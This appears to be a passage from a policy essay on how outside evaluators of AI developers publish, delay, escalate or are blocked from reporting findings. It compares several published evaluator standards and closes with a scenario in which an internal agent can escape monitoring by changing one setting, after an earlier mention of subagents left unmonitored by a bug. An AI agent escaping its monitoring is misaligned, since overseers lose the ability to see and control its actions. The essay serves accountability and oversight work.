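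Outsiders cannot patch a developer's internal model, so they can only press the developer or the government to act. To do that, they need to know that a serious problem exists, but not how to exploit it. An evaluator could therefore publish a short notice early and the details much later. Project Zero began trying something similar in 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker, the product and the disclosure deadline, but no technical details.

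Developers could reasonably object that such notices would invite alarming speculation, which they could not answer without revealing the weakness. One compromise would be to let a developer postpone the notice if it reduces the danger by taking the affected model off sensitive work until the fix is ready.

Many weaknesses would never need a notice. For example, Anthropic fixed a bug within a day that had left some subagents, which are helpers to its AI agents, unmonitored. For a bug like that, quiet repair followed by publication works as well in AI as in other software.

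A fixed publication date also stops either side from choosing a convenient moment. Without one, findings can be old when they appear. Anthropic's August risk report assessed models from mid-July, and METR's *Updates* page dates its last review of the report to 5 November, more than three months later. But a fixed date may arrive before the evidence is complete. The evaluator can then call its conclusions provisional, though readers often miss such qualifications, as Apollo Research found with Claude Opus 4.

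### When the developer refuses

A developer may refuse to let the evaluator publish. In METR's four-company pilot, a company could withdraw without the public knowing. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still makes the review's purpose and dates public. A company that used it would have to explain itself, so it could no longer withdraw without consequence. Readers could not be sure that the findings were bad, since the company might be protecting a trade secret, but they could notice if the same company blocked a second report.

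Charnock and colleagues think an exit clause could persuade more developers to take part, but they recommend guarantees that developers cannot block findings. Allowing a disclosed exit seems reasonable for a reluctant company's first review. It is harder to justify for Anthropic or OpenAI, which have already withstood several critical reports.

A developer may also let the evaluator publish but decline to fix the problem. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator report its findings to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the response. This would require little of the developer and would stop a finding from staying with the team whose work the evaluator criticised. However, the employee may want to play down the finding or may lack the authority to make an expensive change.

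Serious or unresolved problems would then go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a body has more authority, but that helps only if it is independent enough to use it. The two sides also have to define what counts as serious and how long a problem can stay unresolved. An evaluator that is no longer on site may not learn that a weakness remains until its next review.

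The last step is to give a government body a largely unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues suggest reserving this for cases such as a likely breach of the law or an imminent danger. The agreement would name the body, set the threshold and list what the evaluator must still leave out. An official might be able to order a fix, but a developer that fears this outcome may refuse the review, much as pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Charnock and colleagues accept that this step may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

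The choice of government body would matter a lot, because the European Commission could order the developer to act and California's reporting office could not.

Individual evaluators may need their own way to report concerns, because their employer may have a relationship with the developer to protect, as Arthur Andersen had with Enron. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own organisation. They acknowledge that this could add to a developer's legal risk and that its limits are hard to define. California's AI law protects certain employees of the developer, so an outside evaluator would probably have to rely on the terms of the agreement for protection.

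### Where the published standards conflict

Three organisations have published standards for evaluators, and no agreement could easily satisfy all of them.

METR has principles for projects that the public might rely on to understand risks. On publication, it has asked developers for prompt reports, openness about redactions and limits on access, and no veto.

The AI Evaluator Forum has set minimum conditions for embedding evaluators in companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators must have full editorial control and must disclose and manage their conflicts of interest. They must also avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and accept no payment or other reward that depends on the result.

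The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance is for all evaluators, including developers that test their own models. It recommends transparency by default, and AISI calls it a case for maximum transparency. Under the guidance, evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer and explain a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, and the uncertainty in the results.

The guidance also lists what to withhold: dangerous information in test data, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. How much to withhold depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive information, and the developer may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it. When evaluators cannot publish a dataset, they should describe how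 they built and checked it, and perhaps give harmless invented examples.

The most important conflict is over commercial secrets. Amodei would let developers redact them, but the Canadian institute does not list them among the things to withhold. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for developers, notes that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if doing so would reveal a company's intellectual property. The Canadian guidance is mostly about test design and may not have been written with a developer's internal secrets in mind. Still, an evaluator that followed it literally would have little basis for accepting many of Anthropic's redactions.

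Requiring full editorial control is also stricter than most existing terms. It rules out the veto that Anthropic still held over one of METR's reviews in October 2026, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's say over whether Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it. Read strictly, the condition would rule out even a disclosed exit clause, because an editor does not fully control a report that the developer can block.

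METR's funding rules are stricter in some ways than the Forum's conditions. It cannot accept even donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But it receives free model access, which is valuable, and people could disagree about whether that is a significant commercial tie. The auditors that large developers must hire under the Illinois law will have a more obvious commercial tie.

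The standards also differ on when evaluators should reveal a relationship with a developer. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are working on. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to disclose such relationships when they report results. An evaluator can follow both standards if it publishes a report. In its list of published evaluations, METR marks 12 of 15 as partnerships with a developer and the other three, all of Chinese models, as having no company involvement. But if a developer blocks a report, the public may never learn of the relationship.

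### One weakness under two sets of rules

Suppose an evaluator is reviewing how a developer monitors its internal agents. On the tenth day, the evaluator finds that an agent can escape monitoring by changing one setting. The developer's engineers say a proper fix will take four months, and the agents keep working in the meantime. No agent has used the weakness yet, so there is no incident to report to California or New York.

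The loose rules resemble those of the early pilots. The review lasts three weeks and has no escalation procedure. The developer can remove any non-public fact from the report, and it can withdraw without announcing it at any point before it approves publication.

The strict rules follow the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues, including escalation to government as a later step. The evaluator stays on site and publishes every three months. The example adds two deadlines. The board must be told about a serious weakness if it is still unfixed after 14 days, and a regulator must be told if it is still unfixed after 60 days.

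| Days since discovery | Who | What they know under loose rules | What they know under strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Developer | The monitoring team knows | The team and the responsible senior employee know |
| 7 | Regulator | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7 | Public | Nothing | A review is under way |
| 30 | Developer | The team knows, and any managers it chose to tell | The board knows too |
| 30 | Regulator | Nothing | Nothing |
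| 30 | Public | Nothing | A review is under way |
| 90 | Developer | The weakness remains, but the evaluator has left | The weakness remains, and the evaluator is testing partial fixes |
| 90 | Regulator | Perhaps a line in a quarterly summary | The nature of the weakness, since day 60 |
| 90 | Public | A vague mention in a report, or nothing if the developer withdrew | A serious weakness exists, and how the developer has responded |

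Under the strict rules, the first quarterly report comes out about 81 days after the discovery. The developer can redact the setting's name on security grounds, and the evaluator can say that the redaction does not affect its conclusion. Readers learn that agents have been able to escape monitoring for nearly three months, and that the developer kept using them.

For the first month, the strict rules matter mainly inside the company. The board could restrict the agents by day 30, but the public still knows only that a review is taking place. With an early notice like Project Zero's, the public would know from about day 7 that a serious weakness existed, but the negotiation before the review would be harder.

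That drawback matters because a developer that rejects the strict rules may not host a review at all. Its engineers would then never hear of the weakness, whereas under the loose rules they would learn of it on the first day. The choice of rules would hardly matter if they could fix the weakness in an afternoon. Strict rules do the most good when a fix is slow or expensive, but that is also when a developer has the most reason to refuse them.
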